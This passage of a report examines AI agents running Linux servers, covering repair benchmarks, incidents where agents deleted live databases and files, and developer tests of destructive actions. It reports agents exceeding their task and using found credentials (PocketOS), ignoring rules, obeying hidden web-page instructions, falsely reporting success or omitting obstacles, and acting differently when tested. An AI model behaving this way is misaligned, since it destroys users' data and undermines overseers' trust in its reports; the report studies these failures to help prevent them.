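GPT-5.2 restored the most, but Claude Opus 4.5 broke less than half as much and made nearly as many fully correct repairs. If a server is mostly working, an administrator might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.5.

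These models had to answer in one attempt, without testing their answer, though they got a second try if the test program couldn't read it. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks*, Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues (2026) turned four models into agents that could open individual files, edit a copy of the configuration and look at the result. All four restored more and broke less than before. The open models improved most, and their regression rates fell from as high as 34% to below 6%.

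The researchers then gave two of the agents a tool that runs the simulation on the edited copy and reports which requirements it meets. GPT-5 mini's regression rate fell from 4.4% to 1.3%, but so did its fix score, from 45.2% to 40.8%. Asadli and colleagues think the checks made GPT-5 mini more cautious about editing. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, improved on both measures, although its fix score was still only 20%.

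The tool had an advantage that no server administrator has, since it knew every requirement of the healthy network. The closest thing on a Linux server is a set of checks that someone writes before the repair, such as this one, which requests a page from every site on the machine:

```
$ for s in shop.example blog.example; do
>   curl -s -o /dev/null -w "$s %{http_code}\n" "http://$s/"
> done
shop.example 200
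blog.example 502
```

Status 200 means the page loaded, and 502 means the web server got no valid answer from the program behind it. If the blog returned 200 before the agent repaired the shop and 502 afterward, the repair probably broke the blog. The agent can run this check itself, but a person or a separate program should decide what the check covers, so that the agent can't leave out a site it just broke.

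Some direct evidence supports separating the two roles. Li, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications*, had an agent install 11 applications from their source code. Working alone, the agent claimed success every time, but only four passed an outside test with simulated users. When a second agent wrote programs to test each application and the first had to keep working until they passed, all 11 succeeded. This took more than twice as long and used about 3.5 times as many tokens. The second agent probably did better than the judges in Advani's study because it tested the running application instead of reading a transcript.

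### What agents lose by starting from nothing

Most agents start each incident with no record of earlier ones, so they investigate a recurring fault from scratch each time, whereas an administrator who had fixed it once would recognise it.

Li and colleagues built an operator, a program that runs other applications, to measure what this costs. After each repair, its agent writes a playbook with instructions for recognising and fixing that type of fault. It also writes a detector, a short script that looks for signs of the fault. The detectors run continuously without a language model. When one reports a problem, the operator starts an agent and gives it the matching playbook. The agent must confirm that the playbook applies before it changes anything.

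One experiment tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, with and without memory, on 30 incidents, made from SREGym's faults, that repeated known types of fault with different details. Memory cut the median time to finish an incident from 584 seconds to 282 and cut token use by more than half, but it hardly changed the success rate. The agent got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 63% of incidents without memory and 60% with it, a difference of one incident.

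The form of the memory also matters a lot. In a longer test, the researchers ran the same series of 200 incidents with four kinds of memory:

| What the agent could use | Correct diagnosis | Working repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 72.3% | 78.2% | 62.7% |
| Old incidents chosen by a similarity search | 65.3% | 76.6% | 59.4% |
| Old incidents that the agent searched itself | 43.4% | 63.3% | 31.8% |
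| Playbooks and detectors | 75.3% | 80.9% | 65.4% |

The agent did worse with a collection of old incident records than with no memory. Incidents with the same symptoms often have different causes, and once an old record looked relevant, the agent tended to pursue that record's explanation even when later evidence pointed to a different cause. Agents in SREGym also tended to settle on the first plausible cause. The agent did slightly better with playbooks than with no memory, but the difference was less than three points on a single series of incidents, and the researchers who ran the test had designed the playbook system themselves.

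Wrong suggestions did little harm when the agent checked them. In another 30 incidents with new types of fault, the detectors suggested an irrelevant playbook nine times. The agent rejected all nine, and its success rate was the same as without memory.

A playbook can also preserve a mistake. The operator considers an incident resolved once its detectors report that the application is healthy, and a restart can make it look healthy without removing the defect. If the agent then writes "restart the service" into a playbook, later agents will restart it faster and never look for the defect. Since the playbooks are text files, a person can read them and correct the recorded cause. On a small server, the administrator can get much of the benefit from a single file that lists each past fault, how someone confirmed its cause, and what fixed it permanently.

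## How do agents come to destroy data on servers?

Agents mostly destroy data by accident, while working on something else. In the best-documented cases, an agent ran a valid command on the wrong target, such as a live database that it mistook for a test copy. The command worked as designed, so nothing looked like an error. Public reports describe many such accidents, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

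A deletion, unlike most bad repairs, is permanent unless another copy exists. In several of these cases, the agent also deleted the nearest copy.

### What 290 public reports describe

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent run every command without asking.) Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where users report problems to a program's developers. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

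In 158 of the reports, the agent caused confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused known harm. The table covers the 207 reports in the first two groups. Each row excludes reports that lack the relevant information, and one row adds up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or changed files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets such as passwords 17% |
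| Was the harm outside the project it was working on? | Yes 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, made false statements 11% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, not at all 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with a lot of effort 29%, only in part 17%, not at all 23% |

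Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion, and it can be harder to spot. Some agents emptied files or replaced real data with made-up data. An overwritten file still exists, so a check that it exists will pass. A nightly backup that keeps only the latest version will then replace the last good copy with the bad one.

The figures on agents' reactions fit the earlier evidence of agents falsely reporting success. One agent erased a file and then reported no problems, though in some of the cases below the agent did report a problem.

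Harm outside the project often began with a small task. One agent tried to fix a missing header, a file needed to build programs from source code, and removed the whole set of build tools. Another corrupted a settings file while installing an add-on, then deleted the file, along with the settings and access keys for every other add-on. On a server, where many programs share the same libraries and settings, a mistake like this can break services the agent never looked at.

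### Why the reports don't give a rate

Nobody knows how many agent sessions produced these reports. The 158 incidents would work out to about one in every 630 sessions if there were 100,000 sessions, or one in every 630,000 if there were 100 million. Many accidents are also never reported publicly, so even a correct count of sessions would give only a lower limit on the accident rate.

People are more likely to write about a lost home directory than about a file they restored in a minute, so the 40% share of permanent losses is probably too high for accidents in general. The share of users who noticed at once is probably too high as well, because someone who never notices a loss can't report it.

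The reports also can't show which product is safest, because a popular product with a public bug tracker will collect more complaints than a little-used one without one, even if both are equally safe. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, for 37.

Most of these agents were writing software on people's own computers, so the study is good evidence that certain mistakes happen but weaker evidence of which ones are most common on servers.

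### Errors by the model

Zhong and colleagues also looked for causes in all 290 reports, each of which could have several. They found that the harness contributed to 218, the model to 168, and the way users approve commands to 105. The harness count includes many of the 83 weaknesses, which may partly explain why it is the highest.

| Error by the model | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that it should have archived or renamed |
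| Wrong scope | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created |
| Misused tool | 27 | Put quotation marks in the wrong place and wiped a whole drive |
| Ignored instruction | 38 | Acknowledged a rule, then broke it |
| Lost instruction | 28 | Broke a rule that had dropped out of its prompt |
| Followed an attacker's instruction | 21 | Obeyed text hidden in a web page and leaked secrets |

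An agent can destroy data by doing a different job from the one the user wanted (a wrong goal) or by doing the right job in too many places (a wrong scope). For example, an agent asked to delete last month's logs has the wrong goal if it deletes the program that writes them, and the wrong scope if it also deletes this month's logs.

The misused tools are the most instructive for Linux, because the agent understood the task and still destroyed the data. In one report, an agent had to delete a file named `~`. It deleted the user's home directory instead. Such a name is legal, and one way to get it is to run a program that doesn't know that `~/backup` means a directory in the user's home. This invented example shows what Bash does with it:

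```
$ ls
notes.txt  ~
$ echo rm -r ~
rm -r /home/alice
$ echo rm -r ./~
rm -r ./~
```

Bash replaces a bare `~` with the path of the home directory before it starts `rm`, so `rm` receives that path instead of the file's name. Writing `./~` or quoting the name prevents this. Putting `echo` in front of the command makes Bash print the expanded command without running it, so it can be checked before anything is deleted. The agent had probably also added an option such as `-r`, because `rm` needs one to delete a directory but not to delete a single file.

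Variables cause similar accidents. Suppose a cleanup script contains `rm -rf "$OLD"/*`, where `OLD` should hold the path to a directory of old backups. If an earlier step failed and left `OLD` empty, Bash turns this into `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the account is allowed to delete. With `"${OLD:?}"/*`, Bash stops with an error if the variable is empty. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blamed that loss on a "variable collision", which normally means two parts of a program use the same variable name for different things.

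A user can forbid dangerous actions, but the model may not obey. One agent explained that it had concentrated on solving the problem and skipped checking the rules. Other agents no longer had the rule in their context. When a session grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the earlier part with a shorter version, a step called compaction, which can drop instructions. An agent told at nine in the morning not to touch `/srv/archive` may no longer have that instruction by noon. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model alone can't solve this, because the instruction is no longer in the text it receives.

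### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, which makes software for managing car rental bookings, lost its live database on 24 April 2026. The case is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and its hosting company, Railway, published accounts. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, published his the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment separate from the one customers use. It found that a credential didn't match and decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

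To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a kind of password that programs use to access a service. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove internet domain names, but Railway also accepted it for other operations, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request with `curl`, a common command for contacting web services, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

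The volume held the live database. Deleting it took nine seconds and also removed the backups that PocketOS could see. The newest remaining backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

Accounts of the task differ. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, a news article for TechSpot, wrote that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than in a test environment. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from AI, the agent was working on a staging task, as Crane also says. Crane is the only one of these sources with first-hand knowledge of the task, so his version is more credible. But the agent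 could read a file containing a token that worked in production, so it had access to the live system whether or not anyone had intended that.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence of what happened in the model. A model asked to explain a disaster will write an explanation that fits the record, and it may confess because the question prompts it to.

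The agent also claimed to have broken its rules, quoting one that forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume through a web service is far more destructive than anything that rule mentions, but it isn't a git command. A person would see that the rule's purpose covers both. Rules for an agent should still describe the result to avoid, such as data loss, because a list of commands will never be complete.

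### What Railway said, and what happened to the data

Railway published its version a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company confirms the request, the token and the immediate deletion, but disagrees with Crane about the token's rights and the backups.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. According to Abdelwahab, customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest rights available. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's website made it hard to see which kind to choose and that the easiest route led to a token with too much access. He lists no way to limit these tokens by operation, so Crane seems to be right that PocketOS could not have created a token that handled only domain names.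 But a token limited to staging would presumably have failed when the agent tried to use it on production.

The Daily WTF, a website about software disasters, asked why PocketOS had stored the token in its code. Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says only that it was on the user's machine. Either way, an agent that can read a directory can use any password in it. Linux servers often have passwords in configuration files, scripts and shell history.

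Railway had documented that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and Crane saw this happen. But the company also keeps copies at another location in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, and that Railway has recovered the database and the customer has all its data back.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces a post of 27 April in which Crane confirms the recovery, saying that Railway's chief executive has told him the data is back. Jacobs had wrongly described the loss of the most recent three months of data as permanent. Crane doesn't say in the post whether every record survived, so the claim of a complete recovery comes from Railway.

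The data was recovered from copies that PocketOS didn't know about. A volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be restored for 48 hours, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since given both the same delay. People had mostly used the dashboard and scripts had used direct requests, so the company had put its protection where it expected human mistakes. The agent also sent a direct request, but unlike a script, it decided for itself what to delete.

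### A live database as scratch space

In July 2026, an agent wiped a database with a command that sounds harmless, according to a developer's Reddit post retold in the Russian news article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and allowed it to run commands and fix problems by itself.

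The website used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of a database. Prisma keeps a series of migrations, which are scripts that each change the structure, for example by adding a table. It can work out what structure the migrations produce by running them in a scratch database, called the shadow database, which it empties first.

The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, but passed the live database's address as `--shadow-database-url`. Prisma emptied the live database and began to rebuild it from an outdated set of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including the users and their reviews. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

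As with `ss -K`, an option made the command dangerous. To recognise the danger, a person or an agent would have had to know both that Prisma empties a shadow database and that this address belonged to the live database.

The agent then noticed the damage, stopped and told the developer that the database was gone and that this was its fault. Most of the data could be restored from backups and other sources. The developer's post is the only source for this story. The mechanism is real, though, and on the same day Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, announced that version 8 of Prisma has no shadow database and no reset command. Madden was writing for Prisma's own blog, and Prisma has a marketing interest in saying that agents keep wiping databases.

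### Test folders that led to live files

The September case also began with instructions to be careful. A developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing stock options and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. For the last one, the agent had to delete an old test copy and build a new one.

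Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* describes an agent that wrote its own Python script to clean up an old test copy. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders, and these pointed to the live files. The script included a protection against following symbolic links, but Windows treats junctions as a different kind of object, so the script followed them. It deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 7,332 belonged to the test copy and 48,218 were live.

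The agent had foreseen the general danger, but its script checked for the wrong kind of link. That check might have reassured someone who read the script before it ran.

On Linux, `rm -r` doesn't follow symbolic links that it meets on the way, but a small change in the command can defeat this. Suppose `mirror/data` is a link to `/srv/live/data`:

```
$ rm -r mirror/data      # deletes only the link
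$ rm -r mirror/data/*    # deletes the live files
```

In the second line, Bash follows the link to get the file names and passes each one to `rm`. A bind mount, which makes a directory appear in a second place, is closer to a junction, because `rm -r` enters it and deletes the contents. Containers often use bind mounts to reach files on the server itself, so an agent should run `findmnt` to list the bind mounts before it clears out an old container's directory by hand.

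The script also deleted most of the project's Git history, which was stored in the same live folders. A list of file names survived, but the contents did not, and there was apparently no copy on another machine. Claude Code's undo function covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not files deleted by a shell command, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*.

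These details come from one Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar. The account is technically plausible and its numbers are consistent, but no one else seems to have examined the machine.

### A television season and a kernel upgrade

The best-known story from October 2026 may not belong in this section. The Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* to 2027 because the edited episodes had vanished. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season.

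TV4 disputes this. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first reported a technical fault. Its programme director then said that no AI agent had acted on its own and that the main problem was a failed backup. The channel later announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

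The programme director's statement is consistent with an agent deleting the data after a person told it to delete something. TV4's final statement rules this out, but neither the channel nor Mastiff has published enough detail to settle the matter. Until they do, there isn't enough evidence to count the incident as a case of an agent destroying data. Everyone agrees that the backup failed, which would have made any deletion much more damaging, whoever caused it. The raw footage survived, so Mastiff can edit the season again.

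An older case is closer to ordinary Linux administration. In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked an agent he had built to find his desktop computer on the network and log in to it. By his account, the agent did so, then also began to upgrade the computer's software, including the Linux kernel, and edited its boot settings. Afterwards, the computer no longer booted.

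He reported no lost files, and the data on a computer that won't start can often be copied by booting it from a USB stick. The agent had finished its task once it logged in, but it went on to do things a helpful administrator might do on a neglected machine. Zhong and colleagues list this kind of error as "wrong scope". The model was much weaker than today's, but the agent in the PocketOS case similarly took on extra work two years later.

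### How developers test for destructive actions

AI companies run tests that might show whether newer models are more careful, which anecdotes can't do. They publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

The clearest figures come from Anthropic's card of April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on that card, gives the results of a test of destructive actions in a simulated production system:

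| Model | Runs with a destructive failure |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% |

Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, failed about one run in twelve. Its failure rate in real jobs is probably lower, because the test has to give the model opportunities to do harm and most real jobs offer fewer. The ranking is therefore more informative than the percentages. Even at the lowest failure rate in the test, an agent that met ten such situations a day would do damage about once every twelve days.

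The notes on *Claude Code* from the same collection describe Anthropic's second test, which used records of its own staff's real sessions. In each session, a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files, overwriting git history or killing jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each record off just before that action and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 continue from there. Another model then judged whether the new action was destructive.

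Using only sessions from Opus 4.6 would have made the test unfair, because it would have contained only situations where that model had already failed, and almost any other model would have looked better. Anthropic therefore also used sessions from Mythos Preview, which should have favoured Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, which makes the improvement more believable. The test still can't detect mistakes in situations where neither model had gone wrong before.

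The companies' summaries for later models mostly describe the results in words. In May 2026, Anthropic said that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. In June, it reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes such actions to achieve a user's goal. It also examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the model is aware at the time that it is overstepping. If that is right, some of these actions are not simple misunderstandings, and more detailed instructions may not prevent them.

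OpenAI has also treated the problem as a separate risk. Its February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex has a section on avoiding "data-destructive actions", one of the risks OpenAI specially trained the model to handle. In September, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in realistic browsing and office environments and found it significantly less likely than its predecessor to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data.

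The newest card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, is less encouraging. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of agent behaviour, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This matters because an administrator may first learn of a deletion from the agent's report, and the chance of recovering the data can depend on learning of it before the next backup runs.

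All these results come from the companies that sell the models, and they apply to real servers only if the models behave there as they do in tests. A model that suspects it is being tested may take more care than it would on a live machine, and OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. A low failure rate is still a reason to prefer one model over another, but it doesn't justify letting the model work without backups.

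## How does their reliability compare with that of human operators?

Very few studies compare agents and administrators fairly. In the closest one, a model read graphs from real incidents nearly as well as specialists did. Agents are usually faster than people. Both make some of the same mistakes, such as overlooking a failing disk or deleting the wrong database. People still have an advantage on systems they know well, but most tests don't measure it.

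### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would give a person and an agent the same broken server, tools, amount of time and knowledge of the system. Equal knowledge is the hardest to arrange, because someone who has run a server for five years knows things about it that nobody wrote down. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the agent is compared with that person or with a tester hired for the day.

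Most of the benchmarks in earlier sections had no human participants. In SREGym, Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired about 61% of faults, but nobody knows how an experienced engineer would have done in the same 30 minutes. Many studies of human error were done before LLM agents existed, so they have no agent results to compare with.

### Reading graphs from real incidents

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the monitoring company Datadog tested people and models on the same kind of question. *ARFBench* (Xie, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) contains 750 multiple-choice questions made from 142 sets of measurements that Datadog's engineers had shared while dealing with 63 real incidents. Some questions ask whether a graph shows anything abnormal, and others ask when the problem began or whether a change in one graph came before a change in another. A model drafted the answers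 using the engineers' messages, and the researchers checked them by hand.

Four Datadog researchers, two of them specialists in monitoring data, answered a random quarter of the 750 questions (188). The models answered all 750, but the paper also reports how many of the 188 the two best models got wrong (58 and 59), so their scores on the same questions can be calculated.

| Who answered | All 750 questions | The 188 questions |
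|---|---|---|
| Two specialists | – | 72.7% |
| Two other researchers | – | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Toto-1.0-QA-Experimental (Datadog's own model) | 63.9% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.8% | – |
| Always choosing the most common answer | 45.1% | – |

The ten-point gap between GPT-5 and the specialists comes mostly from comparing different sets of questions. On the same questions, the gap is less than four points, which could easily be chance with a sample this small. GPT-5 did about as well as the two researchers who weren't specialists.

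The gap between GPT-5 and the specialists varied widely by type of question. When asked whether a graph showed a problem, GPT-5 scored 82.0%, below the 84.7% it would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The specialists scored 89.3%. At identifying which of several lines on a graph were abnormal, GPT-5 scored 31.6% and the specialists 77.8%, although the specialists apparently answered only nine of these questions. GPT-5 did slightly better than the specialists at judging how large a change was.

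These results are probably out of date. In April 2026, Datadog's *ARFBench Multimodal Time Series Reasoning Leaderboard* had no results for models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The test also covers only one part of an investigation. Neither the people nor the models could run a command or ask for another graph.

### Why 87.2% is a ceiling

Xie and colleagues also report a "superhuman frontier" of 87.2%, which they calculated by combining the answers of one specialist and one model working separately. They counted a question as correct if either of them was right. The paper names GPT-5 as the model in one place and Toto in another, but the two scored almost the same on these questions, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

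The three scores show how much the right answers overlapped. If the specialist was right on 72.7% of questions and at least one of the two was right on 87.2%, the model alone was right on the remaining 14.5%. The other shares depend on which of GPT-5's scores goes into the calculation:

| Who was right | Using GPT-5's score on all 750 | Using its score on the same 188 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48.2% | 54.6% |
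| Only the specialist | 24.5% | 18.1% |
| Only the model | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Neither | 12.8% | 12.8% |

The last column is the better estimate because it uses the same questions for both. It is still approximate, since 72.7% is the average of two specialists and the combined score used only one of them.

In real work, someone has to choose between two different answers without knowing which is right. In this test, exactly one answer was right on about a third of the questions. Choosing at random would score about 71% overall, slightly worse than the specialist alone. To beat the specialist, the pair would have to choose correctly on more than 55% of those questions. A careful person could probably do that, for example by asking the model for its evidence, but the study didn't test it.

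A second specialist would have helped just as much. Both specialists were wrong on only 23 of the 188 questions, so the same calculation gives the pair 87.8%, slightly more than a specialist and a model. The study is therefore good evidence that a second opinion can help, but not that it should come from a model. However, a model is much easier to reach at night, and GPT-5 was right on 11 of the 23 questions that both specialists got wrong.

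### How 21 people ran a web service

The experiment in *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues, 2004) is still one of the most detailed records of how people make mistakes on Linux servers. The researchers built an auction site on eight Linux machines, with two Apache web servers, five application servers running Tomcat and one MySQL database. Simulated customers used the site throughout. The operators were 21 volunteers, and the researchers classed five as experts, five as intermediate and eleven as novices. Each operator got an explanation of the system, a diagram and written instructions, and a special shell recorded every command.

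The volunteers carried out 43 runs and made 42 mistakes.

| Task | Runs | Average time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an application server | 14 | 1 h | Two people made no mistakes |
| Move the database to a faster machine | 8 | 2 h 20 min | Two people left the site unable to log in to the database |
| Upgrade a web server | 5 | 2 h | Three people left the new version dependent on the old one's files |
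| Repair a crashed, misconfigured web server | 8 | 1 h 20 min | Two people found the cause and fixed it |
| Repair three frozen application servers | 4 | 1 h 30 min | All four people fixed it |
| Find a failing disk in the database machine | 4 | 34 min for the one success | Three people gave up after about 2 h |

Of the mistakes, 24 were wrong settings and 14 were incorrect restarts. Nineteen of the mistakes slowed the site down. In the three repair tasks, 7 of 16 people (44%) found the cause. Claude Code diagnosed and repaired a larger share of the SREGym faults, but the comparison means little because the faults and tools were different. Most of the volunteers were graduate students, and none ran this site in their daily work. They started in much the same position as an agent that sees a server for the first time, so a regular administrator would probably have made fewer mistakes.

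Agents make some of the same mistakes as human operators. After seeing Apache log messages that suggested the server was busy and needed a higher `MaxClients` limit, several people raised the limit without asking whether that was the real problem. Agents in SREGym also tended to accept the first plausible explanation.

The failing disk is the closest match. No agent in SREGym suspected the disk, and three of the four human experts in the 2004 experiment missed theirs too. Two of the experts saw several messages about the disk in the kernel log, but ignored them and blamed the network or the database settings. The faults differed somewhat, because the disk in the 2004 experiment mainly made the database slow. Still, telling an agent to read the kernel log won't help if it ignores what it reads, as these two experts did.

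Experience only partly protected operators from making mistakes. Experts made them in a large share of their runs, though they also did most of the hardest tasks. Nagaraja and colleagues proposed testing each change before putting it into service, using copies of real requests on a machine that customers couldn't see. By their count, this would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes, and it should work equally well for changes made by an agent.

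### What outage statistics leave out

Surveys of data centres suggest that people are involved in most failures. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026), in *Annual outage analysis 2026*, write that human error contributes to nine out of ten outages, though the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, doesn't treat it as a primary cause. According to McMorrow Reports' *Uptime's 7th Annual Data Center Outage Analysis Shows Improvement but New Risks*, an article about the previous year's analysis, nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage caused by human error within three years. In 85% of those cases, staff hadn't followed the procedures or the procedures were flawed.

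In *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (2003), Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson studied three large internet services and found that operator error was the biggest single cause of failure in two of them.

None of these figures measures how often people make mistakes, because nobody counted the work that went well. The public reports of agents deleting files don't give an accident rate for the same reason. Suppose an administrator runs 100 commands each working day and causes one serious failure a year. That is one failure in roughly 22,000 commands, but if nothing else goes wrong, human error accounts for 100% of the company's outages. People do most of the work in data centres, so they will contribute to most of the failures even if they are very reliable. Many of the outages in Uptime's surveys also involve power supplies, which have little to do with running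 Linux.

The 85% figure is more useful because it suggests where agents might help. Agents don't get tired or bored and skip steps. But they can lose an instruction when a session gets too long, and they may follow a flawed procedure as closely as a good one. Uptime Institute (2026) similarly says that more automation can cause different kinds of problems.

### How GitLab deleted its own database

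The best-known similar accident to PocketOS's that was caused by a person happened at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects. On 31 January 2017, GitLab's second database server, which kept a live copy of the main one, fell behind under heavy load. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the engineers had to empty the second server's data directory and copy the database over again with the program `pg_basebackup`.

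The engineers didn't know that `pg_basebackup` normally waits silently until the main server starts to send data. When it seemed to hang and printed nothing useful, they changed some settings and traced what it was doing, but still couldn't explain it. A colleague knew about this behavior but wasn't there, and neither GitLab's own instructions nor the official documentation made it clear.

One engineer thought that files left over from earlier attempts might be the problem, so he deleted the data directory again, this time on the main server. He noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB was left, according to GitLab's first notice (GitLab, 2017).

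The daily backups turned out not to exist. The backup program was an older version than the database, so it had been failing, and the mail server had rejected the emails warning of the failures. GitLab restored the database from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a different job. The only other usable copy was almost 24 hours old. The site was down for about 18 hours, and the company estimates that the data loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

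Almost every part of this story also appears in accidents with agents. The engineers couldn't tell whether a silent program was working or stuck, and one of them ran a valid command on the wrong machine. So a similar deletion by an agent doesn't prove that it lacks a basic caution that every professional has.

### Speed and knowledge

Agents are clearly faster. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. This is partly because they look fewer things up and often write a program in a single attempt. The people in the 2004 experiment usually needed more than an hour for a repair, while Claude Code averaged about twelve minutes in SREGym, although the faults were different.

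Agents look fewer things up partly because they have broad knowledge. During the Apache upgrade in 2004, the new version's syntax checker caught three settings that were no longer valid. A model trained on the manuals for both versions would probably have avoided some of these mistakes. Few administrators know Apache, MySQL, Kubernetes and a dozen other programs equally well, but an agent can at least make a reasonable start on all of them.

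However, broad knowledge doesn't always lead to the right conclusion. In one ARFBench question, the first graph shows a queue of work filling up, and the second shows how many copies of a program are available. Gemini 3 Pro read the times correctly but concluded that the queue had filled because copies of the program had disappeared. According to Xie and colleagues, the growing queue had caused the system to start more copies, then overloaded them until they crashed. The model's explanation sounds sensible, but someone who had watched this system under heavy load would be less likely to believe it.

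The tests disadvantage people most by giving them unfamiliar tasks. METR compares agents with skilled professionals who have about five years' experience on average but know little about the particular task. It suggests thinking of these professionals as new employees or freelancers. Matching them does not show that an agent can replace the person who set up the server. But that person's knowledge doesn't help when they are unavailable, as GitLab found when the one colleague who understood `pg_basebackup` was away. Writing that knowledge down helps both the agent and the other staff.

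### Noticing a mistake in time

People often take a long time to notice their own mistakes. In the 2004 experiment, operators could see a live graph of how many requests the site was handling, but they still took 10 to 45 minutes to correct the mistakes for which Nagaraja and colleagues report a time. They never found some of the others. Three novices added a new server to Apache's settings but left it out of the last line, so it never received any requests. They had either not checked Apache's logs or checked the wrong ones.

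Similarly, some agents in DeployBench tested the wrong thing and then reported success. The 2004 study doesn't report how often people claimed to have finished when they hadn't, so it can't show whether people or agents are more honest or careful.

A person has the advantage of being able to notice a mistake and stop a command while it is running, whereas most agents see nothing until it ends. The engineer at GitLab realised he was on the wrong server and stopped the deletion, which saved 4.5 GB of data. An agent in his place would probably have learned of the mistake only after the directory was empty. But nobody could have interrupted the nine-second deletion at PocketOS once the agent had sent its request.

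A fast deletion is equally dangerous whether a person or an agent starts it. But agents carry an added risk because they can run hundreds of commands in the time a person needs for ten, often with nobody watching. An agent that makes fewer mistakes per command than a person could still make more per day.

### Longer tasks are less reliable

An agent's reliability also depends on the length of the job. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a large collection, then fits a curve to the agent's results. A two-hour horizon means that the agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent itself takes.

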